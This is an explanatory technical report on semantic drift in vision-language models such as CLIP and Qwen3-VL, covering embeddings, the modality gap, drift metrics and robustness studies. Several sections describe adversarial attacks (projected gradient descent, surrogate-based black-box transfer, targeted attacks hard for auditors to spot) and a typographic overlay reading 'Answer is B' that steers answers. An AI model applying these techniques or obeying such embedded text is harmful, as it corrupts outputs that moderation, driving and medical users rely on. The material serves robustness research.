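# Semantic drift in the embedding space of vision-language models: how an altered image changes what the model sees

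## How a vision-language model represents an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in pictures as well as text. Some of these models score how well a sentence fits a picture, and others answer questions about the picture in prose. Both kinds first turn the image into vectors (long lists of numbers), and everything they output about the image depends on those vectors. A vector computed from an image or a text is called an *embedding*, and its position reflects the meaning the model assigns to the input. *Semantic drift* is a shift of an image's internal representation towards another meaning, while a person would still say that the image shows the same thing. For example, the model may describe a cat when the photograph still shows a dog. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) lists content moderation, driver assistance and medical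 image interpretation among the areas where decisions already depend on the output of such models.

To see where a shift like this could enter, it helps to follow one photograph of a dog through a model of each kind.

### CLIP and the shared space

OpenAI's CLIP consists of two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that map their inputs into the same embedding space, so one can measure how close an image is to a sentence. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes training both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step embedded a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to move matching images and texts closer together and mismatched combinations (over a billion per batch) further apart.

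"Closer" means a higher *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

To classify the dog photograph, a user writes down some candidate descriptions, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat." The text encoder embeds each description, the image encoder embeds the photograph, and CLIP outputs the description with the highest cosine similarity. A softmax function converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one:

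$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of the image, $g(t_k)$ is the embedding of the $k$-th of $K$ descriptions, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP's temperature was learned during training and ended at 1/100, so every similarity is multiplied by 100 before the softmax.

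This is called *zero-shot classification* because CLIP needs only the names of the classes, not labelled examples of them. Radford and colleagues report 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 object categories, which matches an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The probabilities are relative to the list of descriptions, so if the list omits "dog", another description still ranks first, possibly with a high probability.

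CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the comparison between an image and a description can be illustrated with two. Suppose the description "dog" lies at 0°, the description "cat" at 90°, and the image at 30°. The image is 30° from "dog" and 60° from "cat", so its cosine similarities are 0.866 and 0.5, a difference of 0.366. With a temperature of 1, the softmax would give "dog" a probability of 59%. With CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the odds in favor of "dog" are roughly eight quadrillion to one. Temperature never changes which description scores highest, but a low temperature can make a modest difference in similarity look like certainty.

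### What real similarities look like

The drawing makes CLIP look much better at matching images with texts than it is. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.20 between images and texts, with a large overlap between the scores of matching and non-matching pairs. Real captions typically score somewhat higher. *Modest-Align* (2025) used CLIP to score the image–text pairs in four widely used datasets and found values concentrated around 30 after temperature scaling. This is equivalent to a cosine of about 0.3, or an angle of more than 70° between the embeddings of a photograph and its caption.

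The differences in similarity are small too. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* found a median difference of 0.005 between the right description and the best wrong one. Near a similarity of 0.3, that is a difference in angle of about a third of a degree. After multiplication by 100, it gives the right description a probability of 62%, against 38% for the wrong one, when only those two are compared.

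A lead this small can disappear when the captions are reworded, even if the image stays the same. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows an ImageNet picture of a dog that CLIP classifies correctly when the two options are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog". When the options are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog", CLIP chooses the frog. Changing the caption template can reduce the accuracy of such models by more than 6%.

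The similarities are so low partly because images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 captioned photographs and found all the images in one region and all the texts in another, a separation they named the *modality gap*. All CLIP embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Embeddings within each region were close together, with an average similarity of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts. Both figures are higher than the 0.3 for captions, so the dog photograph is probably nearer to a random photograph of a kitchen than to the words "a photo of a dog". This comparison is rough because the numbers come from different papers.

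Classification survives this because CLIP only ever compares one text with another. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training leaves a gap at right angles to the directions in which images differ among themselves and texts differ among themselves. In that case Pythagoras applies. If $g$ is the vector between the two centres, and $u$ and $v$ are the positions of an image and a text relative to their own centres, then

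$$\|x-y\|^2=\|g\|^2+\|u-v\|^2$$

The gap adds the same amount to the squared distance of every image–text pair, so it does not change their ranking. On a unit sphere, it also lowers every cosine similarity by $\|g\|^2/2$. For a gap of 0.82, that is about 0.34, so in this idealised case no image could have a cosine similarity above 0.66 with any text.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues argue that two randomly initialised encoders place their embeddings in separate narrow cones before training begins, and that the training objective then preserves the distance between them. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and training both on images of handwritten digits. A gap still opened at low temperatures,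 so the objective can apparently produce one without any initial separation, at least in a toy setting with tiny images. Under either explanation, a single similarity of 0.25 is little use for measuring a shift in meaning unless it is compared with the image's similarity to other descriptions.

### Visual tokens in a generative model

Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, can answer questions about the same photograph in ordinary sentences. Nobody has to supply a list of descriptions, because a language model writes the answer word by word. Qwen3-VL must first turn the photograph into input the language model can use, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how it does this.

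The software cuts the image into small square patches, and a vision encoder computes a feature vector for each patch. A small two-layer network, the merger, then compresses each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring feature vectors into a single vector of the size the language model uses. Many papers call this kind of component a *projector* because it projects image features into the language model's space. The resulting vectors are the *visual tokens*. For a photograph divided into 32 × 24 patches, the encoder produces 768 feature vectors and the merger reduces them to 192 visual tokens, each representing one fixed block of the image. The input to the language model contains these tokens alongside the text of a question such as "What animal is this?". *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the closely related Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the patch vectors enter the language model's context like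 the embedding of any other token.

In the first stage of training, the Qwen Team kept the vision encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text recognition data. The merger therefore had to learn to produce vectors that the existing language model could already use. The team then trained all three parts together.

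Besides the final output of the vision encoder, Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder, converts them into tokens and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. The Qwen Team adapted this from an earlier design, DeepStack. Zhang and colleagues point out that these four streams of visual tokens are all the visual input that the language model receives.

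The language model cannot check the image tokens against the picture, because only the encoder receives the pixels. If the tokens from the dog's part of the photograph resemble those that a cat would have produced, the language model can only compare them with the other tokens, the wording of the question and its general knowledge of which scenes are plausible. This may sometimes make an answer odd or hesitant, but it cannot verify that the tokens match the picture. Rephrasing the question does not change the image tokens. Some systems let a model zoom in on part of an image, which produces new tokens, but they come from the same kind of encoding.

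Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this dependence in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. They recoloured one object at a time from red to blue in 64 photographs, producing 128 pairs of images that differed in the colour of a single object. They then gave Qwen3-VL the original photograph's tokens, but at the language model's main input they replaced the tokens for the region around the object with those from the recoloured version. In the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, this changed 65–74% of the answers about the object's colour. As a control, they also asked about an object that had not been recoloured, and at most four of those 128 answers changed in any condition.

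The answers that did not change are weak evidence of any checking, since the tokens for the rest of the scene and all three additional streams still came from the original photograph. Swapping only the additional streams changed no answers in these two models. In the original DeepStack model, by contrast, 63% of answers followed the later streams and 5% followed the main one. Which stream determines the answer therefore depends on the model. In each model, anyone who controls the tokens in that stream has considerable control over the answer.

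### Adversarial examples

Du and colleagues exchanged tokens inside the model. An outsider can usually change only the image, but that can be enough to change the model's output, as researchers knew before CLIP. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image classifier output a wrong label. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". They called such inputs *adversarial examples*.

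Szegedy and colleagues also compared their alterations with random noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet left 51% of them correctly classified. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size, and many tiny changes that push the same way can add up.

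Later work usually defines a "small" alteration by a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the alteration, the condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. Digital images normally store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 allows each number to change by at most four steps, or 1.6% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124. A budget of 1/255 allows a change of at most one step. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every value at once, which means 921,600 values in a picture of 640 × 480 pixels.

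Even a budget of 2/255 is enough to make an unprotected model fail. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measured the average accuracy of one standard CLIP model over 16 datasets at 65.60% on ordinary images and 0.35% on images altered within that budget. The budget is a proxy for invisibility and does not measure what people notice, but changes this small are hard to spot.

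The standard search method is *projected gradient descent*, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established as a benchmark. The method repeatedly computes which direction to move each pixel value to serve the attacker's aim, takes a small step in that direction, and moves any value that has left the budget back inside it.

Computing those directions requires the model's internal weights and gradients. An attack by someone who has them is called a *white-box* attack. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks them, as is typical with a commercial service. The attacker can then try many images and watch the outputs, or alter the image using an open *surrogate model* in the hope that the change also affects the closed one. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of their altered images also misled networks with a different design or different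 training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the surrogate for a vision-language model is typically a CLIP encoder, because the attacked model often builds on a similar one.

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack must lead it to a chosen meaning, such as "cat". The two are equivalent in the two-dimensional drawing, where "cat" is the only alternative to "dog". With thousands of possible descriptions, the targeted attack is harder to carry out. It is also harder to detect from the output because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a successful one produces a coherent alternative description, which gives a human auditor little reason to suspect tampering.

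## What semantic drift is and how it is measured

The word "drift" can refer to any of three effects of altering an image. The alteration can move the image's embedding, which is *displacement*. It can bring the embedding closer to a wrong description relative to the right one, and this shift in meaning is *semantic drift*. It can also change the model's answer. Semantic drift requires displacement, but a large displacement does not prove that the meaning has shifted. Much semantic drift can occur before the model's answer changes.

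In the previous section's two-dimensional drawing, "dog" is at 0°, "cat" is at 90° and the photograph is at 30°. An alteration could move the photograph's embedding to 40°, 50° or −30°.

| Position of the image | Distance moved | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" | Lead of "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° (original) | 0 | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.366 | dog |
| 40° | 0.17 | 0.766 | 0.643 | 0.123 | dog |
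| 50° | 0.35 | 0.643 | 0.766 | −0.123 | cat |
| −30° | 1.00 | 0.866 | −0.500 | 1.366 | dog |

The move to −30° is almost three times as long as the move to 50°, but it takes the image further from "cat" without changing its similarity to "dog". Distance alone therefore doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. The model's answer is also a poor measure, because at 40° it is still "dog" even though "dog" has lost two thirds of its lead over "cat".

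### Displacement and its direction

Researchers usually measure displacement as the Euclidean or the cosine distance between the embedding $f(x)$ of the original and the embedding $f(x')$ of the altered version:

$$d_2=\|f(x')-f(x)\|,\qquad d_{\cos}=1-\cos\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

If every embedding has length 1, as in CLIP's comparisons, Euclidean distance and cosine distance determine each other, because $d_2^2=2\,d_{\cos}$. Euclidean distances of 0.35 and 1.0 then correspond to cosine distances of 0.06 and 0.5. Vectors inside a language model vary in length, so the two measures can give conflicting results there.

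Neither formula contains a description, so neither can register a direction of meaning. Cui and colleagues write out the missing part. Let $\Delta=f(x')-f(x)$ be the displacement as a vector, and $g(t)$ the embedding of a description $t$, also of length 1. The lead of description $t_i$ over description $t_j$ changes by

$$[g(t_i)-g(t_j)]\cdot\Delta$$

Only the part of $\Delta$ parallel to the line between the two descriptions affects the choice between them. In the drawing, $g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat})$ is $(1,-1)$. The move to 50° is $(-0.223,\,0.266)$, which lowers the lead by 0.489. The move to −30° is $(0,-1)$, which raises it by 1.

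The length of $\Delta$ limits how much the lead can change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most $\|g(t_i)-g(t_j)\|$ times $\|\Delta\|$. The two descriptions in the drawing are 1.41 apart, so eliminating a lead of 0.366 takes a displacement of at least 0.26. Leads in real CLIP models are much smaller, with a median of 0.005 in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*. The average text similarity in *Mind the Gap* corresponds to a distance of about 1 between two texts. With these values, the minimum displacement is on the order of 0.005. Competing descriptions such as "dog" and "wolf" are probably more alike than two random texts, which raises the minimum somewhat.

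Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested how closely distance and lead are related in CLIP, using 2,000 road scenes. The lead was a hazard score, calculated as a scene's highest similarity to any hazardous description, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", minus its highest similarity to any harmless one, such as "a clear lane ahead". Richards then degraded every picture in seven ways at five strengths and recorded how far the embedding moved, how much the hazard score changed, and whether the score changed sign.

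The rank correlation between displacement and change in score (1 would be a perfect match) ranged from 0.71 for JPEG compression to 0.27 for masks covering part of the image. Fog and JPEG compression each reversed 10.8% of verdicts, although the correlation for fog was half as high. Motion blur reversed the most verdicts, 24.2%, mostly because the model missed hazards, while masks mostly caused false alarms. Displacement can't distinguish these two kinds of error because it measures how far an embedding moves, not in which direction.

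A plot of the change in score against the displacement filled a cone. Large changes in score occurred only with a sizeable displacement, but a given displacement could go with almost any change up to the edge of the cone. Richards estimated by eye that this edge had a slope of 0.05 to 0.07, whereas the inequality would allow 0.70 to 1.10. Ordinary degradation apparently moves embeddings mostly in directions that are irrelevant to the choice between two descriptions. This probably does not hold for an attack, because an attacker can compute an alteration that moves the embedding along the line between them.

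Some of the reversed verdicts may have been correct, because the largest masks covered 60% of the picture and could have hidden the pedestrian. Richards had no labelled hazards to check the verdicts against. The result still shows that one cannot infer the change in score from the distance.

*Fisher-IRG* (2026) found something similar in the language model Mistral. It paired perturbations that moved an internal representation by nearly the same distance (within 10%) and compared their effects on the model's output probabilities. In 24.1% of the pairs, one perturbation had 2 to 17 times the effect of the other.

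A model's output can change even when the measured displacement is small. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) made models write much longer outputs, while the CLIP embeddings of the altered images generally stayed close to those of the originals. However, CLIP embeddings may miss movement inside the attacked models, and the attack also altered the text prompt. Conversely, *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) moved embeddings a long way with pixel changes below 5% of the full range, which left the pictures almost indistinguishable from the originals to a person. The embeddings moved along the main axes of variation in the space rather than along the line between two descriptions, so the distance alone does not imply that CLIP would name a different object.

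### Margins and lists of descriptions

The lead in the table is a simple case of what Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, call the *semantic margin*. It is the image's similarity to the correct description $t^{*}$ minus its similarity to the best wrong one:

$$m(x)=\cos\big(f(x),g(t^{*})\big)-\max_{t_j\neq t^{*}}\cos\big(f(x),g(t_j)\big)$$

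The model answers correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. According to Liu and colleagues, the margin often collapses or turns negative under attack, as the image's embedding moves towards "hard negatives", the wrong descriptions that already fit the image best. In their illustration, the embedding of a dog image moves towards "wolf". The change $m(x')-m(x)$ is the most direct measure of semantic drift because it depends only on how well the right description fits the image relative to the wrong ones.

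This measure depends on which descriptions are on the list. If "wolf" is not listed, movement towards "wolf" shows up only through its effect on the descriptions that are. The best wrong description can also change between the original and the altered image, and the margin may stay steady even when it does. Richards found that under motion blur, the leading hazardous description stayed the same in only 31% of cases, and the leading harmless one in 38%.

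Comparing the model's full list of probabilities before and after the alteration does not remove this dependence. The usual measure of difference between two such lists is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cui and colleagues show that, for small displacements, this measure weights the direction between each pair of descriptions by the product of their probabilities. CLIP's low temperature often concentrates the probability on a few descriptions, so movement among the others barely changes the divergence.

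A longer and more general list helps. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with a fixed bank of prompts from seven broad categories, which they keep separate from the classes that the model has to choose between. The similarities form a vector $s(x)$ with one entry per prompt. The overall change is

$$\|s(x')-s(x)\|$$

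Vashagh and Razavi-Far apply this formula to a received image and lightly transformed copies of it, but it works equally well for an original and its altered version. The individual entries show which meanings have become stronger and which weaker, but combining them into one number discards this information. In the drawing, where the two descriptions are at right angles, the number equals the displacement, which is 0.35 for the move to 50° and 1.0 for the move to −30°. The number would also be large if an image moved closer to all texts at once, even if their ranking had not changed. The modality gap makes such a movement possible.

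### Control drift and the map of visual tokens

Whether 0.35 is a lot depends on how far apart image embeddings usually are. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that CLIP embeddings concentrate in a thin, off-centre shell, so even unrelated images are fairly similar. The average similarity of 0.47 between two photographs in *Mind the Gap* corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 1.03. By that standard, the harmless move to −30° shifts the embedding about as far as replacing the photograph with a different one.

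Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, turn this comparison into a measure. They compute the average distance between the embeddings of unrelated images, the *control drift*, and express displacement as a share of it:

$$R=\frac{d\big(e(x),e(x')\big)}{\text{average of } d\big(e(x_i),e(x_j)\big)\text{ over unrelated images } x_i,x_j}$$

Here $e$ is the internal vector being examined and $d$ is the chosen distance. They also report Cohen's $d$, which is the average displacement minus the average control distance, divided by their pooled standard deviation. A strongly negative value means that the alteration moves an image's vector far less than swapping in a different image would. A value near zero means that the two sets of distances largely overlap.

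Measuring drift relative to control drift makes models and distance measures easier to compare, but it still doesn't show the direction in which an embedding moved. An embedding that has moved by 100% of control drift is as far from the original as an unrelated image typically is. It need not be near any unrelated image, just as two towns 100 kilometres from Paris need not be near each other. Wani and colleagues sometimes write that large displacements bring an image into the regions of unrelated images, which their distances do not establish.

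Generative models also offer a grid of vectors to examine, one for each patch of the image. Wani and colleagues measure how much neighbouring vectors differ with the *Dirichlet energy*:

$$E(Z)=\sum_{(i,j)\sim(i',j')}\|z_{i,j}-z_{i',j'}\|^2$$

The vector $z_{i,j}$ belongs to the patch in row $i$ and column $j$, and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring patches. The energy is low if the vectors change gradually across the picture. The difference $E(Z')-E(Z)$ is positive if an alteration made the map rougher and negative if it made the map smoother. The energy stays the same if every vector moves by the same amount in the same direction, even if that direction leads from "dog" to "cat".

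Measuring displacement, or the change in a margin, a similarity vector or the energy, requires the original image. Experimenters have it, but someone who receives a single suspicious picture does not. That person can only measure something like the *latent drift* in *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), which is the distance the embedding moves when one adds noise or another transformation to the received picture. This distance shows how sensitive the embedding is to new changes, but not how far earlier changes have already moved it.

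### Hard cases and other uses of the term

The definition of semantic drift assumes that a person would still say the altered image shows the same thing, but sometimes it is unclear whether they would.

Anyone would still call the dog photograph a dog after it is rotated by 30°, but a good encoder might well represent the tilt, so some displacement is correct. Drift begins when the margin for "dog" falls. If the question is whether the ball lies above or below the dog, however, the rotation may change the true answer, an exception that Wani and colleagues acknowledge for spatial questions. As a check, they altered 100 pictures from another test, GQA, in ways that cannot move any object. Gaussian blur changed 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, but brightness and contrast adjustments changed at most 1.8%. Moved objects therefore cannot fully explain the unstable answers, although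 blur may remove a detail that a question asks about. A person judging whether an alteration should change the answer has to consider the question as well as the picture.

If the dog has a sign reading "cat" around its neck, a person would still say that the picture shows a dog with a sign. The word "cat" is in the picture, so it is not an error for the embedding to move a little towards it. But the margin of "a photo of a dog" over "a photo of a cat" may fall, which would look like drift. A fairer test would include "a dog with a sign that says cat" among the correct descriptions, or ask directly which animal the picture shows. If the model then answers "cat", that is semantic drift even though everyone can see the alteration, because the definition requires an unchanged human reading, not an invisible alteration.

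The semantic margin is undefined for a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, because the drawing has no single correct description. One can instead follow the form of Richards's hazard score and subtract the highest similarity to any unacceptable description from the highest similarity to any acceptable one. A change from "duck" to "rabbit" then does not count as drift, but a change to "teapot" does. This works only if people agree on which readings are acceptable, so the definition probably should not be applied to a photograph so blurred that viewers disagree about what it shows.

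This report uses "semantic drift" for cases where only the image changes and the model and question stay fixed. Other papers use the term differently. In *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which deals with models that control robots, it refers to subtle inconsistencies in the instructions, for example in how they describe an object or its position. *How a Bit Becomes a Story* (Haider, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the image and prompt fixed and flips individual bits in the model's stored weights. It measures drift in the resulting captions, mainly as the distance between the sentence embeddings of the new caption and a reference caption. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) defines a "Semantic Drift Score" as one minus a cosine similarity, like $d_{\cos}$ above, but compares the embeddings of the same prompt in a clean and a manipulated text encoder.

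### Stable answers and moving representations

Of these studies, Wani and colleagues' most broadly compared changes in a model's answers with changes in its internal representations. They asked whether a model's representation stays the same when its answer does. They tested eight open models from three families: Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion, and Gemma-3 with 4 and 12 billion. Most of the detailed results are for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, in four runs of 3,500 images each. They counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

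The researchers shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped them by up to 16 pixels, shrank them to 90%, or rotated them by 30° in either direction. They also placed a box on the picture with text such as "Answer is B", always naming an option the model had not chosen. None of these main alterations was an attack in the usual sense. As controls for the text, they used the same box with random characters and an empty box.

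| Alteration | Answers changed | Images with at least one changed answer | Displacement as a share of control drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6.2% | 16.8% | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Scaling and padding | 8.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Text "Answer is …" | 19.2% | 23.9% | 77.7% |
| Random text | 6.4% | 8.6% | – |
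| Empty box | 4.3% | 4.4% | – |

At least one alteration changed the answer for 37.6% of the images. This share depends on the number of versions tested, which was about 24 per image, excluding those with random text or empty boxes. A single version changed the answer in 7.9% of cases. Shifts affected more images than scaling did because each image had eight shifted versions and only one scaled version.

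Covering part of the picture with a box changed 4.3% of the answers. Adding meaningless characters to the box raised this to 6.4%, and readable text raised it to 19.2%. The increase from 6.4% to 19.2% must come mostly from what the text says. Wani and colleagues interpret the text overlay as an instruction that enters the model through the pixels, and explicitly not as a failure of vision. This makes the overlay, which had by far the largest effect of any alteration, the most doubtful example of semantic drift.

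The alterations corrected almost as many answers (2,690) as they made wrong (2,821). The misleading text changed only 10.7% of the answers that the model had originally gotten right. These models are much less stable when an alteration is computed specifically to change their answers. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 changed 95% of the answers on 400 images.

Larger models were no more stable. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 61.7% with 2 billion parameters to 65.4% with 4 billion and 65.7% with 8 billion, while the text overlay changed 19.2%, 27.0% and 19.6% of answers, respectively. The larger Gemma-3 model was more accurate than the smaller one (53.0% versus 47.0%), but the share of images with at least one changed answer was also higher (67.1% versus 47.1%). In LLaVA-OneVision, that share rose from 19.9% to 25.5% with model size. The largest Qwen3-VL model had the highest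 flip rate in its family, but its accuracy fell to 44.1% under this scoring method, and Wani and colleagues do not rely on its result.

These figures are better evidence that scale doesn't improve stability than that larger models are more fragile, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was more stable than the 4-billion one. The most stable model, the small LLaVA-OneVision, answered only 33.0% of the questions correctly. Stability with such low accuracy is not much of an achievement, because a model that always chose the same letter would be perfectly stable.

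One kind of movement in the same study fits the definition badly. On POPE, a test that asks whether a certain object is in the picture, Qwen3-VL answered "No" to almost every question when given a blank image. Where the model had wrongly reported an object in the unaltered picture, alterations tended to push it back towards "No", which corrected the error. The image seems to have lost some of its meaning without acquiring another. A margin between "Yes" and "No" cannot distinguish this loss from a change to a different meaning, because it would fall in both cases.

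### How much weight the 77.7% can bear

Wani and colleagues report a displacement of 77.7% under the text overlay. They measured it on vectors from the last layer of the language model, where image and question have already mixed, rather than on the image's own embedding. They read these vectors at five points. Two are at the end of the input, before the model has written anything, and the other three are averages over the words of an answer. The 77.7% comes from one of the answer measures, for which the model saw the options but answered in its own words, so a change in the answer's wording also changes the vector.

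The paper acknowledges that vectors from freely written answers also carry variation in the generated text, and says it bases its conclusions on the vectors from the end of the input and on answers tied to the options. But its comparison with control drift for this model uses the free answers, where the effects are strongest.

The overlay already affects the vector at the end of the input, before any answer exists. With an open question, the similarity between the original and altered versions was 0.866 under the text overlay, 0.963 under rotation and between 0.98 and 0.99 under the other geometric changes. The overlay moved this vector the most, but 0.866 can't be converted into a share like 77.7% without the control drift for the same vector. Raw distances can't replace that share, because the result depends on the measure. By Euclidean distance, the overlay moved the end-of-input vector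 about twice as far as the free-answer vector (1,027 against 484), but by cosine it moved the free-answer vector further.

The 77.7% is also an average, with a standard deviation of 88.6 percentage points. For a quantity that cannot be negative, this implies a long tail, so many images probably moved much less while some moved further than the distance to an unrelated image. The figure is much lower for Gemma-3, where dividing the reported displacements by control drift gives 9% to 32% for the text overlay, depending on the model, the test and the type of answer. In the smaller Gemma-3 on SEED-Bench, rotation moved the free-answer vector slightly further than the overlay did (0.045 against 0.042), although the paper describes the ranking of the alterations as consistent across model families.

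According to the paper's title, representations differ while the answer stays the same. Testing this directly would require the displacement for unchanged answers alone. The tables give it only for all cases together, but it can be roughly estimated. The overlay left 80.8% of the answers unchanged. If the vectors for changed answers moved by the full control distance on average, those for unchanged answers must have moved by about 72% of it. If the vectors for changed answers moved twice that far, those for unchanged answers still moved by about 49% of the control distance. So the free-answer vector very likely moved considerably in many cases where the chosen option stayed the same.

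This still does not fully support the title, because the unchanged answer and the vector come from different prompts. The unchanged answer is the option with the highest probability. The vector comes from a separate free-form answer, which may have changed even though the option did not.

Dirichlet energy is the only measure reported separately for cases where the answer changed. Under the text overlay, it fell by an average of 33.87 over all cases and 34.27 where the answer changed, with standard deviations of about 60. Under rotation, it fell slightly less where the answer changed (66.76) than over all cases (72.73). Wani and colleagues read their tables as showing larger deviations for changed answers, but that reading seems too generous because the differences are small and go in both directions.

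On MMMU, a test with questions from many academic subjects, rotation changed the energy by 17.66 in both Gemma-3 models, presumably because they share a vision encoder. The text overlay left the average energy almost unchanged in both (0.29 and 0.37), yet it altered 20.2% of the smaller model's answers and 31.8% of the larger one's. In Qwen3-VL, the overlay evidently rearranged the patch vectors about as much when the answer stayed the same as when it changed. This fits the thesis that the embedding can move without changing the answer, but it also means the energy is of little use for predicting which answers will change.

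## Why small pixel changes can move an embedding far

An embedding doesn't have to move far before CLIP's answer changes. An attacker can move it far enough with barely visible changes to the image, even though much stronger random noise often makes no difference. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for this. Some compete, but most address different parts of the problem.

### Many small changes that add up

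Early guesses blamed the extreme irregularity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse, that networks are too linear. A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so an alteration $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. The largest change within a budget ε comes from moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

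$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the score grows with $n$, while the budget stays the same.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the weight vector has length 1 and all its entries are the same size, each entry is $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0026. If each input can change by at most 4/255, it can shift the score by only 0.00004, but all the inputs together can shift it by 6.1 when the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.016. The aligned alteration has 388 times the effect of the random one, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. To match it, random changes would have to move each value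 by six times the full range, which is impossible.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the unaltered picture typically scores no more than 1, so the alteration affects the score more than the picture does. This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because trained weights do relate to pictures, which can produce much higher scores, and because equal weights are the attacker's best case. If all the weight were on 1% of the inputs, the aligned shift would be 0.61.

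The same sum applies to CLIP if its encoder is roughly linear near the original image. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how strongly each pixel value affects each embedding coordinate. The pixel change $\delta$ then moves the embedding by about $J\delta$. The weight vector for the lead of description $t_i$ over $t_j$ is $J^{\top}[g(t_i)-g(t_j)]$, with one entry per pixel value.

Goodfellow and colleagues' best evidence is that a single straight step is often enough to cause an error. They computed the gradient once and moved every pixel by the full budget in the direction given by the gradient's sign. In a highly irregular network, the gradient at the starting point should be a poor guide to what happens further away. Yet with a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, this step raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Training the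 deeper network on random noise of the same size only lowered its error rate on the altered digits to 86.2%. A budget of 0.25 is large, although people can still read the digits. On a photograph, a change of about one step in an 8-bit encoding was enough to change the label from GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time.

The linear explanation is not literally true. Many networks consist of units that are linear except for a change of slope at a threshold, so the whole network is exactly linear only within small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an original image to its altered version crosses many such regions, and that the directions computed by the one-step method cross more of them than random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

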